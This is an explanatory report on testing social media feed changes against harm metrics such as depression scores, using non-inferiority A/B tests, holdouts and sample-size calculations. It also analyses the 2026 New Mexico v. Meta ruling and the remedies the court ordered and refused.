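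Averaging over all users can similarly hide harm. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist, who thinks "addiction" is the wrong word for most users but may be right for a small number whose use severely impairs their lives. If a change worsened the mental health of 3% of teenagers by half a standard deviation and left the rest unaffected, the average would move by only 0.015 standard deviations. Lubin and Gilbert anticipated this problem and wanted separate results for groups at risk, with extra participants from each. The 2025 version adds the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 0.1% by time spent.

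The 2023 proposal allows the first metrics to be provisional because the science is uncertain. The authors write that doubt about where to set them is a reason for humility but not for delay, and step 9 allows for revision as evidence comes in. This answers much of the dispute well, because a test does not assume that social media is harmful. If the critics are right that a particular product change is harmless, the metric should not move and the company can release the change. The main drawbacks would be the work of measurement and occasional false alarms.

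The answer is less convincing when a product passes its tests. Lubin and Gilbert call randomised trials the "gold standard", but *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that no method in this field is one, and that reviewers have been wrong to rank such trials above observational research. Randomised trials are still the best way to tell whether one change affected the people who received it, though they can miss slow or widespread harms. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had passed every test while its users as a whole became worse off.

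### Who may choose the metrics

Companies would have to build the metrics into their products but would have no say in choosing them. Lubin and Gilbert write that the criteria must come from "legitimate sources that clearly reflect the will of affected publics", but they are less definite about what those sources are. They prefer a body of experts, but also mention a democratic decision by a legislature, as well as an agency that sets targets and carries out inspections. They also say that companies could adopt the whole system voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with giving them no say in the metrics.

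Expert panels may disagree. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports shared less than 1% of their sources, and professional bodies have drawn different conclusions from similar research. Whoever appointed the panel could therefore strongly influence which metric it chose.

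The National Academies committee recommended that the International Organization for Standardization convene companies, academics and civil society groups to write standards for platform design and data use. It makes sense to consult companies because they know their own systems best, but if they also had a vote, they would be helping to set the standards used to judge them.

Researchers' independence is a concern on both sides of the debate. boyd (2026), in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, says that newly released court documents show Meta trying to stir up academic opposition to Haidt. The post says that many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing about this, and Odgers says that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape what she says. In the 2025 paper, Lubin and two co-authors disclose that they are retained as experts for an attorney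 general in social media litigation, and another co-author has received research funding from Google. Lubin later testified in New Mexico's case against Meta. None of this shows that anyone's findings are wrong, but it would matter when appointing people to a panel with the power to stop a product.

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide which harms matter and how much worsening is tolerable, because these are questions of value. Experts are better qualified to decide whether the PHQ-2 or a sleep tracker measures the harm well. Both should settle their part before a test begins and revise it only between rounds. Otherwise, a company that failed could demand a new metric, and a regulator who disliked a product could look for a metric the product would fail.

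Lubin and Gilbert think reporting requirements alone could achieve much in the United States. They assume that clear public evidence of harm would persuade platforms to change. Several of Meta's and TikTok's own unwelcome results had little effect on their products, although those results were private at the time. Lubin and Gilbert also argue that binding limits under their system should have a better chance under the First Amendment than rules about content, because the system measures the health of a population and never judges individual posts. The courts have not tested that argument.

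Lubin and colleagues see the courts as a more immediate source of authority. A judge who found a company liable, or approved a settlement, could appoint independent researchers and make the company pay for their work. In a settlement, a company can also accept limits that a legislature might not be able to impose. Tobacco companies, for example, agreed in settlements to marketing restrictions similar to some that courts had struck down. But court remedies get less public and expert scrutiny than legislation, and some go wrong. Critics have blamed a settlement with opioid distributors for making it harder to supply medicines that treat opioid addiction. A judge could give a metric legal force long before Congress did, but teenagers, parents and researchers outside the case might have no say in choosing it.

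## How a harm test could decide whether a feed change is released

The 2023 proposal does not specify how much worse a harm metric must get before a company has to stop a change, or how the company could show that a change stays below that level. A suitable method is the non-inferiority test, which checks that something new is not worse than what it replaces by more than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses this test for commercial metrics. In the paper's example, a team that wants people to play more music must also show that podcast listening has not dropped by more than the margin. A regulator or a court could similarly require a company to show that a feed change does not increase depression by more than a set margin.

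### One ranking update, from test to decision

The app, the update and the results in this example are invented. An app with 50 million users wants to give predicted viewing time more weight in its ranking. A regulator has chosen the PHQ-2, the two-question screening test for depression, as the accountability metric. It has also set a harm margin, the largest worsening that a change may cause and still go ahead, of 0.02 standard deviations (SD). The rule is:

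release only if: upper 95% bound of the rise in depression score < 0.02 SD

The app gives the new ranking to one randomly chosen group and keeps another on the old one. After four weeks, it asks both groups the survey questions, which cover the previous two weeks. The difference between the two groups' average scores is the estimated rise. A different random sample would give a slightly different answer, so the app also calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95 out of 100 such ranges would contain the true rise. The upper bound is the top of that range.

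A margin of 0.02 SD is small for any one person. If one SD is 1.5 points on the PHQ-2's scale of 0 to 6, the margin is 0.03 points, equivalent to three in every hundred users giving one answer that is a step worse. The margin matters more across a whole app. If 10% of users already score high enough to need a fuller assessment, a rise of 0.02 SD would increase that share to roughly 10.35%, or 175,000 more people. The margin is also a third of what adults gained by leaving Facebook for six weeks.

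A more exact version of the rule of thumb applied to Instagram's like counts gives the number of answers the app needs:

answers per group ≈ 15.7 / margin²

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages, 1.96 corresponds to the 95% interval, and 0.84 gives a harmless change an 80% chance of passing. For a margin of 0.02, the app needs 15.7 / 0.02², or about 39,000, answers per group. If 5% of the people it asks reply, it must send about 785,000 invitations to each group.

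| Answers per group | Estimated rise (SD) | 95% interval | Decision under the harm margin | Decision if only a significant worsening blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | 0.003 | −0.011 to 0.017 | Release | Release |
| 39,000 | 0.010 | −0.004 to 0.024 | Do not release | Release |
| 39,000 | 0.017 | 0.003 to 0.031 | Do not release | Do not release |
| 4,000 | 0.030 | −0.014 to 0.074 | Do not release | Release |

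The last column shows the results under a more familiar rule, which lets a change go ahead unless the test shows a statistically significant worsening. The test with 4,000 answers found the largest rise of the four, yet the change would go ahead because the estimate was so imprecise. Under this rule, a company could get almost any change released by asking few people. Under the harm margin, a small test will usually fail, so the company has a reason to run a larger one.

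With this margin, a change that truly raises depression by 0.02 SD would still pass about one time in forty, and a harmless change would fail one time in five. After a failure, the company could collect more answers, but only under rules fixed in advance. Otherwise it could repeat the test until the change passed.

False alarms also become more common as the regulator adds metrics. Schultzberg and his co-authors show that when a change must pass every guardrail test, a company needs larger samples but doesn't need to make each test stricter. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing the test on each of five independent harm metrics, it would pass all five only 33% of the time. The app would need about 69,000 answers per group to bring that back to 80%.

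### The same test for girls aged 13 to 15

An average over all users can hide harm to a small group, so the regulator also needs a separate result for girls aged 13 to 15. That result requires just as many answers as the one for all users, because the number required depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the population.

On this app there are two million girls of that age.

| Harm margin (SD) | Answers per group | Invitations to both groups at a 5% response rate | Share of all the girls |
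|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 1,570,000 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 251,000 | 13% |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 63,000 | 3% |

The app could run the strictest test perhaps only once, because a single run would involve asking nearly everybody. A wider margin makes testing easy, but it allows more harm to the group that most needs protection.

It would be better to reduce the number of invitations needed. If the app paid participants and 20% replied, it would need a quarter as many. It could also survey the same girls before the update and adjust for their earlier scores. If the earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.6, this adjustment would cut the number of answers needed by 36%. Together, these steps would bring the total back to about 251,000 invitations while keeping the margin at 0.02.

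For groups too small even for this, Lubin and Gilbert suggest statistical models that estimate a group's result partly from the results of similar groups. These models help when the groups react alike, but they could miss a harm that affects only one of them.

### Forty small changes

A large enough test will pass an update that raises depression by 0.005 SD, as the rule intends. But forty such updates in a year could add up to 0.2 SD. To detect the effect of one update, the app would need about 630,000 answers per group, or 12.6 million invitations per group at a 5% response rate. It could detect a combined effect of 0.2 SD with about 400 answers per group by comparing users who received all forty updates with users who received none.

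A yearly rise of 0.2 SD is probably far too pessimistic, since it is more than three times what adults gained by leaving Facebook. But even forty updates of 0.001 SD each would add up to 0.04 SD, twice the margin, and the app could detect that total with about 9,800 answers per group.

The total harm from several feed changes may differ from the sum of the harms measured for each one. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* warns that ten experiments with a 1% improvement each don't guarantee a 10% gain, because features interact and can take use away from one another. Harms could also combine unpredictably, so a company has to measure the total directly.

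Car makers once had a similar problem. According to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, American road deaths per mile rose in the early 1960s, partly because cars were getting heavier and their interiors had more chrome and less fabric. Nobody meant to hurt drivers, but many small choices made to sell cars combined to cause thousands of deaths a year.

A margin for single updates could make a gradual rise in harm look acceptable. With a margin of 0.02 SD, forty updates in a year that each raised depression by almost that much would raise it by almost 0.8 SD in total without breaking the rule. The regulator would need a second margin for the total increase over the year.

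### Where to put the test

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. No company could survey 1.57 million people for each experiment. Lubin and Gilbert would exempt trivial changes, such as a new button colour, and describe three designs for the rest.

| Design | Comparison | Best suited to | Main weakness |
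|---|---|---|---|
| Single rollout | Users with one new feature and users without it | A new product or a major ranking change | Misses small effects |
| Team holdout | Users with all of one team's recent changes and users with none of them | Teams that release small changes continuously | Misses harm from several teams' changes in combination |
| Whole-product holdout | Users of the current product and users kept on an older version | Any product | Does not show which change did the damage |

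The worked test above covers a single rollout. Large companies already release major features in a few places first and then to more users in stages, so they could add the harm metric at each stage. If an early stage is too small to give a clear result, Lubin and Gilbert would let the company continue the evaluation after release, as drug regulators sometimes do. The company must then be able to withdraw the feature later.

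Many product teams already keep a holdout group of users who don't receive their changes, to measure how much engagement those changes have added. Under the proposal, teams would also compare depression scores between the holdout group and the users who received the changes, at least once a quarter. Each change would not have to pass the test on its own, so a team could offset a slightly harmful change with a helpful one. This would leave teams much more freedom than a veto on every release.

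If a whole-product holdout has a bad result, the company must go back to the last version that passed. This penalty is severe because a rollback also removes improvements that people like. The threat of a rollback would give the company a strong incentive to find the harmful change on its own.

The company could narrow the search by starting a new holdout group every quarter. If depression scores are similar in the January and April groups but higher in the July group, the cause is probably something the company released between April and July. If ten updates in that quarter each raised scores by 0.005 SD, the total increase would be 0.05 SD, which takes about 6,300 answers per group to detect.

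Lubin and Gilbert suggest comparing each quarter's product with the previous version, which means the baseline changes every quarter. If a product gets 0.01 SD worse each quarter, every comparison shows a decline of only 0.01 SD, but after two years the product is 0.08 SD worse than where it started.

*Better Feeds*, a 2025 Knight-Georgetown Institute report by researchers and technology experts, recommends that platforms continuously run holdout experiments lasting 12 months or longer, publish the combined results, and have an independent auditor check them. Its guidance for governments worldwide adds that platforms should measure and publish the total harm their recommender systems do to groups at risk.

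*Better Feeds* specifies no holdout result that would require a platform to change anything, so the holdouts would inform the public but not bind the company. It is stricter about minors. A platform would have to give them a non-personalised feed by default if it did not know enough about what is valuable to them in the long term. Like the harm margin, this rule restricts the company when evidence is missing.

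### When short tests mislead

A four-week test is useful only if it predicts what happens later. Sigerson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that a long test rarely reverses the direction of the effect found in a short one. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

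This is reassuring for companies, but the evidence is about engagement and retention and doesn't show that depression follows the same course. The known exceptions also include changes to content quality and notifications, which a harm test would need to cover. Sigerson and colleagues describe these three exceptions, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) also describes two of them.

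| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the notifications most relevant to each user | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, from a test group's ranking | After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, the group was less active |
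| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and was above the holdout group's |

In all three cases, the more restrained version looked worse for the company at first and better later, so deciding after a month would have led to the wrong commercial choice each time. Workshop participants thought such reversals are overrepresented in published research because they make interesting papers.

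More often, an effect keeps its direction and grows. When a social media app changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect on depression grew at the same rate, a rise of 0.01 SD after four weeks would become 0.02 SD. A regulator could allow for this by setting a tighter margin for short tests, or by treating a pass as provisional until the long holdout confirms it.

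The model itself may need time to adapt. Zheng and Zhao (2025) note that A/B tests often underestimate a new version that only a few users have, compared with the established version that serves everyone else. They worry that companies will miss good ideas, but the same bias could also hide harm, because a feed that becomes more compelling as its model learns would be least compelling during the test.

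In 2018 Facebook ran something close to a whole-product test of well-being. It surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users who had its "meaningful social interactions" changes with a holdout group that had gone without them for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the survey found no difference in general well-being. It could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations if half of the respondents were in the holdout group, or about 0.03 if a tenth were. These changes, which Facebook's own staff blamed for angrier posts, might well have passed a harm test based on general well-being.

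A binding test can still miss harm if it measures the wrong outcome. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, but often change how many people report particular experiences. One platform told them that "a narrow scope works", because it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it hard to improve well-being in general. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, it found no change in general well-being but a 2% fall in reports of negative social comparison.

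For single rollouts, a question about a specific bad experience would probably work better than the PHQ-2. Instagram's 2021 survey already asked users whether other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves, and 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said yes. A test would need about 7,800 answers per group to rule out a rise of two percentage points in that share. The PHQ-2 could then be part of the year-long holdout, where slow effects have time to appear.

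### If only one user in twenty answers

The sample formula accounts for chance but not for who chooses to answer. If an update raises harm by one SD for 2% of users and does not affect the rest, the true average rise is 0.02 SD, exactly at the margin. But if the harmed users are half as likely to answer as the others, they make up only about 1% of responses, and the estimated rise is about 0.01 SD. The update would then pass more than 25% of the time instead of 2.5%. A larger survey with the same response rates would reduce random error but not this bias.

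People who have stopped using the app are even easier to miss. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments include too many highly active users and may leave out anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. A teenager who deletes the app because it makes her miserable would not see an in-app survey.

The best remedy is to recruit participants before assigning them to a version, and to contact them afterwards by email or text message whether or not they still use the app. The evaluators would then know who dropped out and how those people scored at the start. They should also compare the two versions' response rates. If 5% of the old version's users answer but only 4.5% of the new version's do, the update has affected who responds, and the test should not count as a pass until the evaluators explain the gap.

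### Gaming the survey

Once a release depends on a depression score, Goodhart's law applies to that score too. A company could ask the depression questions on a Saturday morning, or just after a run of funny videos. It could split a risky update into ten smaller updates that each pass. It could also look for wording that never produces bad results. Cunningham and colleagues report that small differences in wording often change the answers, and that companies can experiment until they find an innocuous question that supports a controversial decision.

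A participant in the 2026 workshop described how an ordinary metric can stop predicting what it was chosen to predict once a team tries to raise it. A team finds that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, so it sends a notification every seven days. More people are then active after seven days, but this no longer predicts whether they will be active after sixty.

Several platforms have trained models to predict how users will answer questions about individual posts, and use the predictions to rank posts. A model trained on answers to questions about depression could help if it led the feed to show fewer harmful posts. But it could also learn what to show people shortly before the survey to improve their answers. The regulator should therefore set the survey's wording, and the outside evaluators should choose the participants and the timing.

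Evaluators also need a measure that the company does not control. *Long Term User Value* (2025), a short Knight-Georgetown Institute paper published with *Better Feeds*, recommends outside surveys of whether people regret their time on a platform. Lubin and colleagues point to the University of Southern California's Neely Center, which asks the public about bad experiences on named platforms, with questions that companies had used internally. Its results for X and Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, match other evidence. Outside researchers cannot tell which version of an app a person had, so their surveys can't replace the company's test. But if a platform's own scores improved every quarter while users reported worse experiences in outside surveys, evaluators would have reason to examine how the platform produced its scores.

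### Consent and cost

Randomised tests expose some people to a product that may be worse for them. TikTok, for example, withheld its safeguard against streams of similar videos from a test group that included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. Two US senators have asked the company why it put minors in such groups (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). New York's attorney general has added the experiment to the state's lawsuit (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). TikTok says it regularly tests new features, as most companies do, and denies that this makes the app less safe for the users in those tests.

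A harm test is easier to defend than TikTok's experiment, which withheld a change the company had built as a safeguard. In a harm test, nobody yet knows which version is safer, and the aim is to find out before everyone has the new one. In the worked example, the new ranking would first go to 785,000 of the app's 50 million users, under 2%, whereas without a test it might go to all of them.

The company should still protect the people in the test. An ethics board outside the company could approve each test and stop it early if the results looked bad. Holdout groups should receive safety fixes at the same time as everyone else. This would also make the comparison stricter, because the company could not use a safety fix to offset harm from its other changes.

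Informed consent is harder to reconcile with the statistics, because people who volunteer may not be typical. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) discusses the alternative of studying users who choose a feature for themselves, but people who choose differently also differ in other ways. Researchers checked several such methods against a 21-month experiment on advertisements at Pandora, an internet radio service, and found that the methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. For teenagers, a paid panel with parents' permission is probably the best compromise, even if its members are somewhat unusual.

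Cost is a serious obstacle for outsiders. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* describes an independent ranking experiment with a target of 15,000 users, for which recruitment was slower and more expensive than hoped. One test with a 0.02 SD margin needs 78,000 answers. Small companies couldn't get that many either, since an app with a million users would get only 50,000 answers at a 5% response rate, even if it invited everybody.

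A large platform can invite users from inside its app at little expense. The main burdens are the delay and the work of keeping an old version running. Both are familiar to platforms, since at least seven already run tests of a single feature for three months or longer, and Spotify says companies typically keep 1–5% of users in a holdout group. On the app with 50 million users, even a 1% holdout group would contain half a million people.

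### Effects on people outside the test

A test that assigns individual users can miss harm that passes between them. Suppose a new ranking makes teenagers post more flattering pictures of themselves, and their friends feel worse as a result. If 1% of users have the new ranking, they and the control group see almost the same pictures, because nearly all their friends are still on the old version. The full effect has two parts:

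effect after full release = direct effect + effect through other users

Suppose an update raises users' depression by 0.005 SD directly and by another 0.03 SD through its effects on other people. The test measures about 0.005 SD, so the update passes, but depression rises by 0.035 SD after release.

Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and then spread to other American colleges in stages, which let economists study its effects on whole communities. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This figure includes effects on students who never joined but whose friends did.

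The study is better evidence for the method than for harm from today's feeds, because Facebook had no ranked News Feed until late 2006. It also does not show that effects through other people are large, because its result is close to the 0.09 SD improvement among individuals who left Facebook for four weeks in the 2020 deactivation study.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth, gives stronger evidence that an app's effect on one user depends on what other users do. College students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. A student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is talking about, so students stay on an app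 that many of them would prefer nobody used. A test that takes one student at a time off TikTok, or gives one student a calmer feed, includes the harm of being left out but not the benefit of everyone changing together.

To measure effects through other users, a company can randomise whole schools or regions, so that most of a teenager's friends have the same version. This takes more answers, because pupils at one school resemble each other and each additional answer adds less information. The sample must grow by a factor of:

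1 + (answers per school − 1) × correlation within schools

With 20 answers per school and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.38. A margin of 0.02 SD would require about 54,000 answers per group, from some 2,700 schools. Assigning the update by region is more practical, because the company knows roughly where its users are but often not which school they attend. Regions also include friendships between students at different schools. The company could release the update in half the regions now and, if it passes the test, in the rest six months later, much as Facebook reached colleges at different times.

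Even randomising by region would miss most of the harm caused by changes in what creators make, because a video made in Ohio can appear in every region's feeds. A company could release an update in a few countries first and watch how creators there respond, but with only a dozen or so countries to compare, the uncertainty would be far larger than a margin of 0.02 SD.

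## New Mexico v. Meta: harm found in the design, no order to change the algorithm

A court that finds a platform harmful can order changes that the company would not make voluntarily, and in principle these could include a harm test. On 6 August 2026 Bryan Biedscheid, chief judge of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, found that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to maximise engagement in ways that harmed teenagers. He limited how long teenagers in the state may use the apps and when Meta may send them notifications, and ordered the company to pay $567 million towards treatment and other services. But he granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". Abatement is a court-ordered remedy that reduces a continuing public harm rather than compensating for past injury.

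Federal law was only part of the reason the judge didn't order Meta to change its algorithm. The judge also thought the state's requests were too vague to measure, a problem that better drafting might have solved.

### A jury's penalty and a judge's remedy

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the case into two phases. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its apps. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used a platform but would not have if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million. For comparison, about 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in March 2024.

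In the second phase, held in May without a jury, the judge had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole community, such as the right to reasonably clean air. The state asked for $3.7 billion, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (KANW, 2026) lists an independent monitor among the state's other demands. The state also wanted fundamental changes to Meta's apps and algorithms, and Meta warned that it might withdraw from New Mexico if it had to follow impractical orders (DRG News, 2026).

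Meta compared itself to the owner of a polluting factory. It argued that a court could make the owner stop the emissions and repair the damage, but could not demolish the factory or obstruct production. The judge accepted the comparison but still ruled against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

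IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the $567 million has to pay for reducing the harm, because New Mexico law generally does not allow damages for a statutory public nuisance. Treatment gets $420 million, screening gets $90 million, and education, referrals and administration share the remaining $57 million. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years because a longer one would treat harms that do not yet exist. He also reduced the sum to reflect Meta's market share and excluded funding for new clinics.

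The judgment totals $942 million, including the jury's penalty, according to the state briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (New Mexico Legislature, 2026). Meta also faces a $25 billion penalty in a separate New Mexico case about deceiving users over Facebook's privacy, according to *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (PBS News, 2026).

### How much harm the judge attributed to social media

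Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science who testified for the state, gave the most specific estimates. He based them on medical research and a 2023 survey of New Mexico school pupils, adjusting for the other risk factors the survey recorded.

| Young people in New Mexico with | Share who would not have the problem but for social media |
|---|---|
| At least one mental-health concern (ages 11 to 17) | 21% |
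| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |

Ward also estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has a mental-health concern because of social media. If these children are 21% of everyone that age with a concern, nearly half of the age group has at least one, so the category must be broad.

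The usual formula for such a share is:

share due to exposure = p × (RR − 1) / [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and RR is the rate of the problem among them divided by the rate among everyone else. The formula gives the right answer only if the exposure causes the whole difference between the two groups.

In another exhibit in the case, high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. If half of all students used it that often, the formula would attribute 15% of depression symptoms to heavy use. Even if nearly all of them did, the result would only just reach Ward's 26%, so he must have defined exposure differently or found a larger difference in risk. The judgment does not give the figures he used.

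Ward's estimate is also towards the high end of what experiments have found. If 30% of teenagers have symptoms of depression, removing 26% of those cases would leave about 22% with symptoms, which is equivalent to everyone improving by 0.24 standard deviations. That is four times what adults gained by leaving Facebook for six weeks, and somewhat more than the 0.19 found for depression in a review of 32 smaller trials. The comparison is rough, because Ward was estimating the effect of all social media on teenagers, probably over years. But his survey data come from a single point in time, so they can't separate cause from effect.

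Meta's expert Justin McCrary criticised Ward's analysis, but the judge thought McCrary's presentation of the data was incomplete. Three other experts for Meta, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge found their approach too restrictive and noted that none of them regularly treats patients. Not treating patients is a weak reason to discount their evidence, since Ward's expertise is also in statistics and modelling.

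The finding against Meta doesn't depend on the 21%. The judge had a better reason in the legal test for causation, which didn't require the state to prove that Meta was the only cause or to settle the scientific debate. He accepted that abuse, neglect and community violence also put New Mexico's teenagers at risk, but he applied the rule that a defendant is responsible for the harm it causes even when the victim is unusually vulnerable. He also wrote that more anxiety, depression and lost sleep would be a "highly probable result" of Meta's practices even without the evidence about percentages.

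It also did not matter that more American teenagers used other apps every day. In a 2024 survey, 73% used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The judge relied on a California case in which makers of lead paint were held jointly responsible for a nuisance, and on school staff who said Instagram caused them the most trouble.

Ward's figures cover social media as a whole, so they can't show how much harm comes from notifications, infinite scroll or ranking. They helped the state prove its case, but a judge could not use them to decide which feature to change.

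### What the court heard about ranking

Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta ranks posts to maximise engagement for everyone, including teenagers. An internal presentation from June 2023 supported his testimony, describing the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

Narayanan also testified that Meta could use the same technology for other ends. A model that improves at predicting engagement could instead improve at meeting safety goals. He suggested that Meta could:

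- optimise for educational goals
- give more weight to safety and well-being
- ask users more often what they truly value
- rely less on impulsive behaviour as a signal
- measure value over the long run instead of in very short experiments, which he found were common practice at Meta

These suggestions would raise different problems if a court ordered them. Enforcing an educational goal would require someone to decide which posts are educational, and a judge who did so would be choosing what teenagers see. An order to run longer experiments would not favour any kind of post, and it would be easy to check because Meta records when its tests begin and end.

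Nathaniel Lubin testified as an expert on abatement. The judge cited him on what Meta knew about addictive features, on the weaknesses of its published reports, and on its heaviest users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day on that app alone. The judgment does not discuss Lubin and his colleagues' 2025 plan for court-appointed researchers, and the judge ordered nothing like it.

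### What he ordered and what he refused

The measures apply to Facebook and Instagram accounts in New Mexico for five years. The judge wrote that he was largely adopting Meta's own proposals on addiction and problematic use.

| Subject | Decision | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month across both apps | None given |
| Push notifications to under-18s | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours | Messages from connected users and urgent alerts may continue |
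| Like counts for under-18s | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them | Hiding them leaves the posts unchanged |
| Recommending minors' accounts to adults they are not connected to | Banned | These recommendations create the greatest risk of sexual exploitation |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change | Rivals use them too, and they affect how posts appear |
| Ranking algorithm | No change | Vague requests, interference with the business, and federal law |
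| Independent monitor | Refused | Unclear what the monitor would measure, or by what standard |
| Strict age checks | Mostly refused | Children's privacy law, and the risk of driving users to other apps |

The limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day. A teenager who spends 290 minutes a day on Facebook uses it for about 145 hours in a 30-day month, so the limit would cut that by at least 38%. It would not affect a teenager who spends two hours a day on the apps, even if those hours are between midnight and two in the morning. A teenager could also use all 90 hours in ten days, at nine hours a day. The limit is still much stronger than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, because a teenager cannot bypass it with a passcode.

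All these limits depend on Meta knowing how old its users are. The judge called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but concluded that federal children's privacy law barred him from ordering Meta to collect the necessary data from young children. If Meta's software flags a user as possibly under 18, Meta must treat them as a minor until they prove they are an adult. The limits will not apply to teenagers whom the software misclassifies as adults.

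The ban on recommending minors' accounts restricts design, because it applies whatever the teenager has posted. It is an exception to the judge's statement that he granted no relief on the design of algorithms. He had strong grounds for it in Meta's internal documents. Meta found in tests in June 2019 that 26% of the people its software recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual abuse, were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Compliance with the ban is easy to check with test accounts.

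The judge relied on education to address the harms of autoplay, infinite scroll and recommended posts. Meta must show teenagers a banner with links to safety information at least once a week. It must also show new users under 18 a daily screen for their first 30 days, on subjects such as setting their own time limits or resetting the algorithm to escape a "rabbit hole" of similar posts. Relying on education is in tension with the judge's finding that for many users it is "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling and very difficult to stop". Most users had quickly skipped TikTok's similar "take a break" videos.

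### Naming the pollutant

The judge's objection to a monitor is probably the most useful part of the decision for anyone drafting a future request. He wrote that in an ordinary pollution case, a monitor measures the air and reports whether identified pollutants are at satisfactory levels. New Mexico, by his analogy, wanted its monitor to choose the pollutants, decide how much of each was acceptable, and perhaps make the factory produce something else. He similarly described the requests about the algorithm as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". The judgment doesn't reproduce the wording of those requests, so readers can't tell how fair his description was.

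A narrower request could have specified a harm metric and a limit on it. For example, the state might have asked that Meta withdraw any ranking change that increased the share of 13-to-15-year-olds using Instagram after midnight by more than one percentage point. The monitor would then have had to check only whether Meta had run the test properly and obeyed the result. Such an order would have left Meta's ranking objective in place, and the judge would not have had to manage the product.

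A test of this kind in New Mexico alone could measure teenagers' behaviour fairly precisely, but depression much less so. Suppose Meta split its roughly 195,000 teenage Instagram users in the state into two equal groups. If 5% of them answered a survey about depression, the smallest harm margin the test could use would be about 0.057 standard deviations, nearly three times the 0.02 in the earlier worked example. Meta's logs cover every user, so a test of late-night use could have a margin of about 0.013. To measure depression more precisely, a court would need to recruit far more of the teenagers or accept data from other states.

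Meta was the only company before the judge, so he also worried that restricting autoplay on Instagram might simply send teenagers to TikTok or YouTube. He thought legislatures or government agencies should regulate features that the whole industry uses. His concern is reasonable, and the experiments in which people left Meta's apps for others support it. It applies less to a rule that only stops new changes from making a specified harm worse, because Instagram could keep everything that currently helps it compete.

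### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two federal protections limit what American courts can order a platform to do with its feed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If one user defames another, for example, the victim generally can't sue the platform for carrying the post. The First Amendment protects the platform's own speech from government interference, including by courts.

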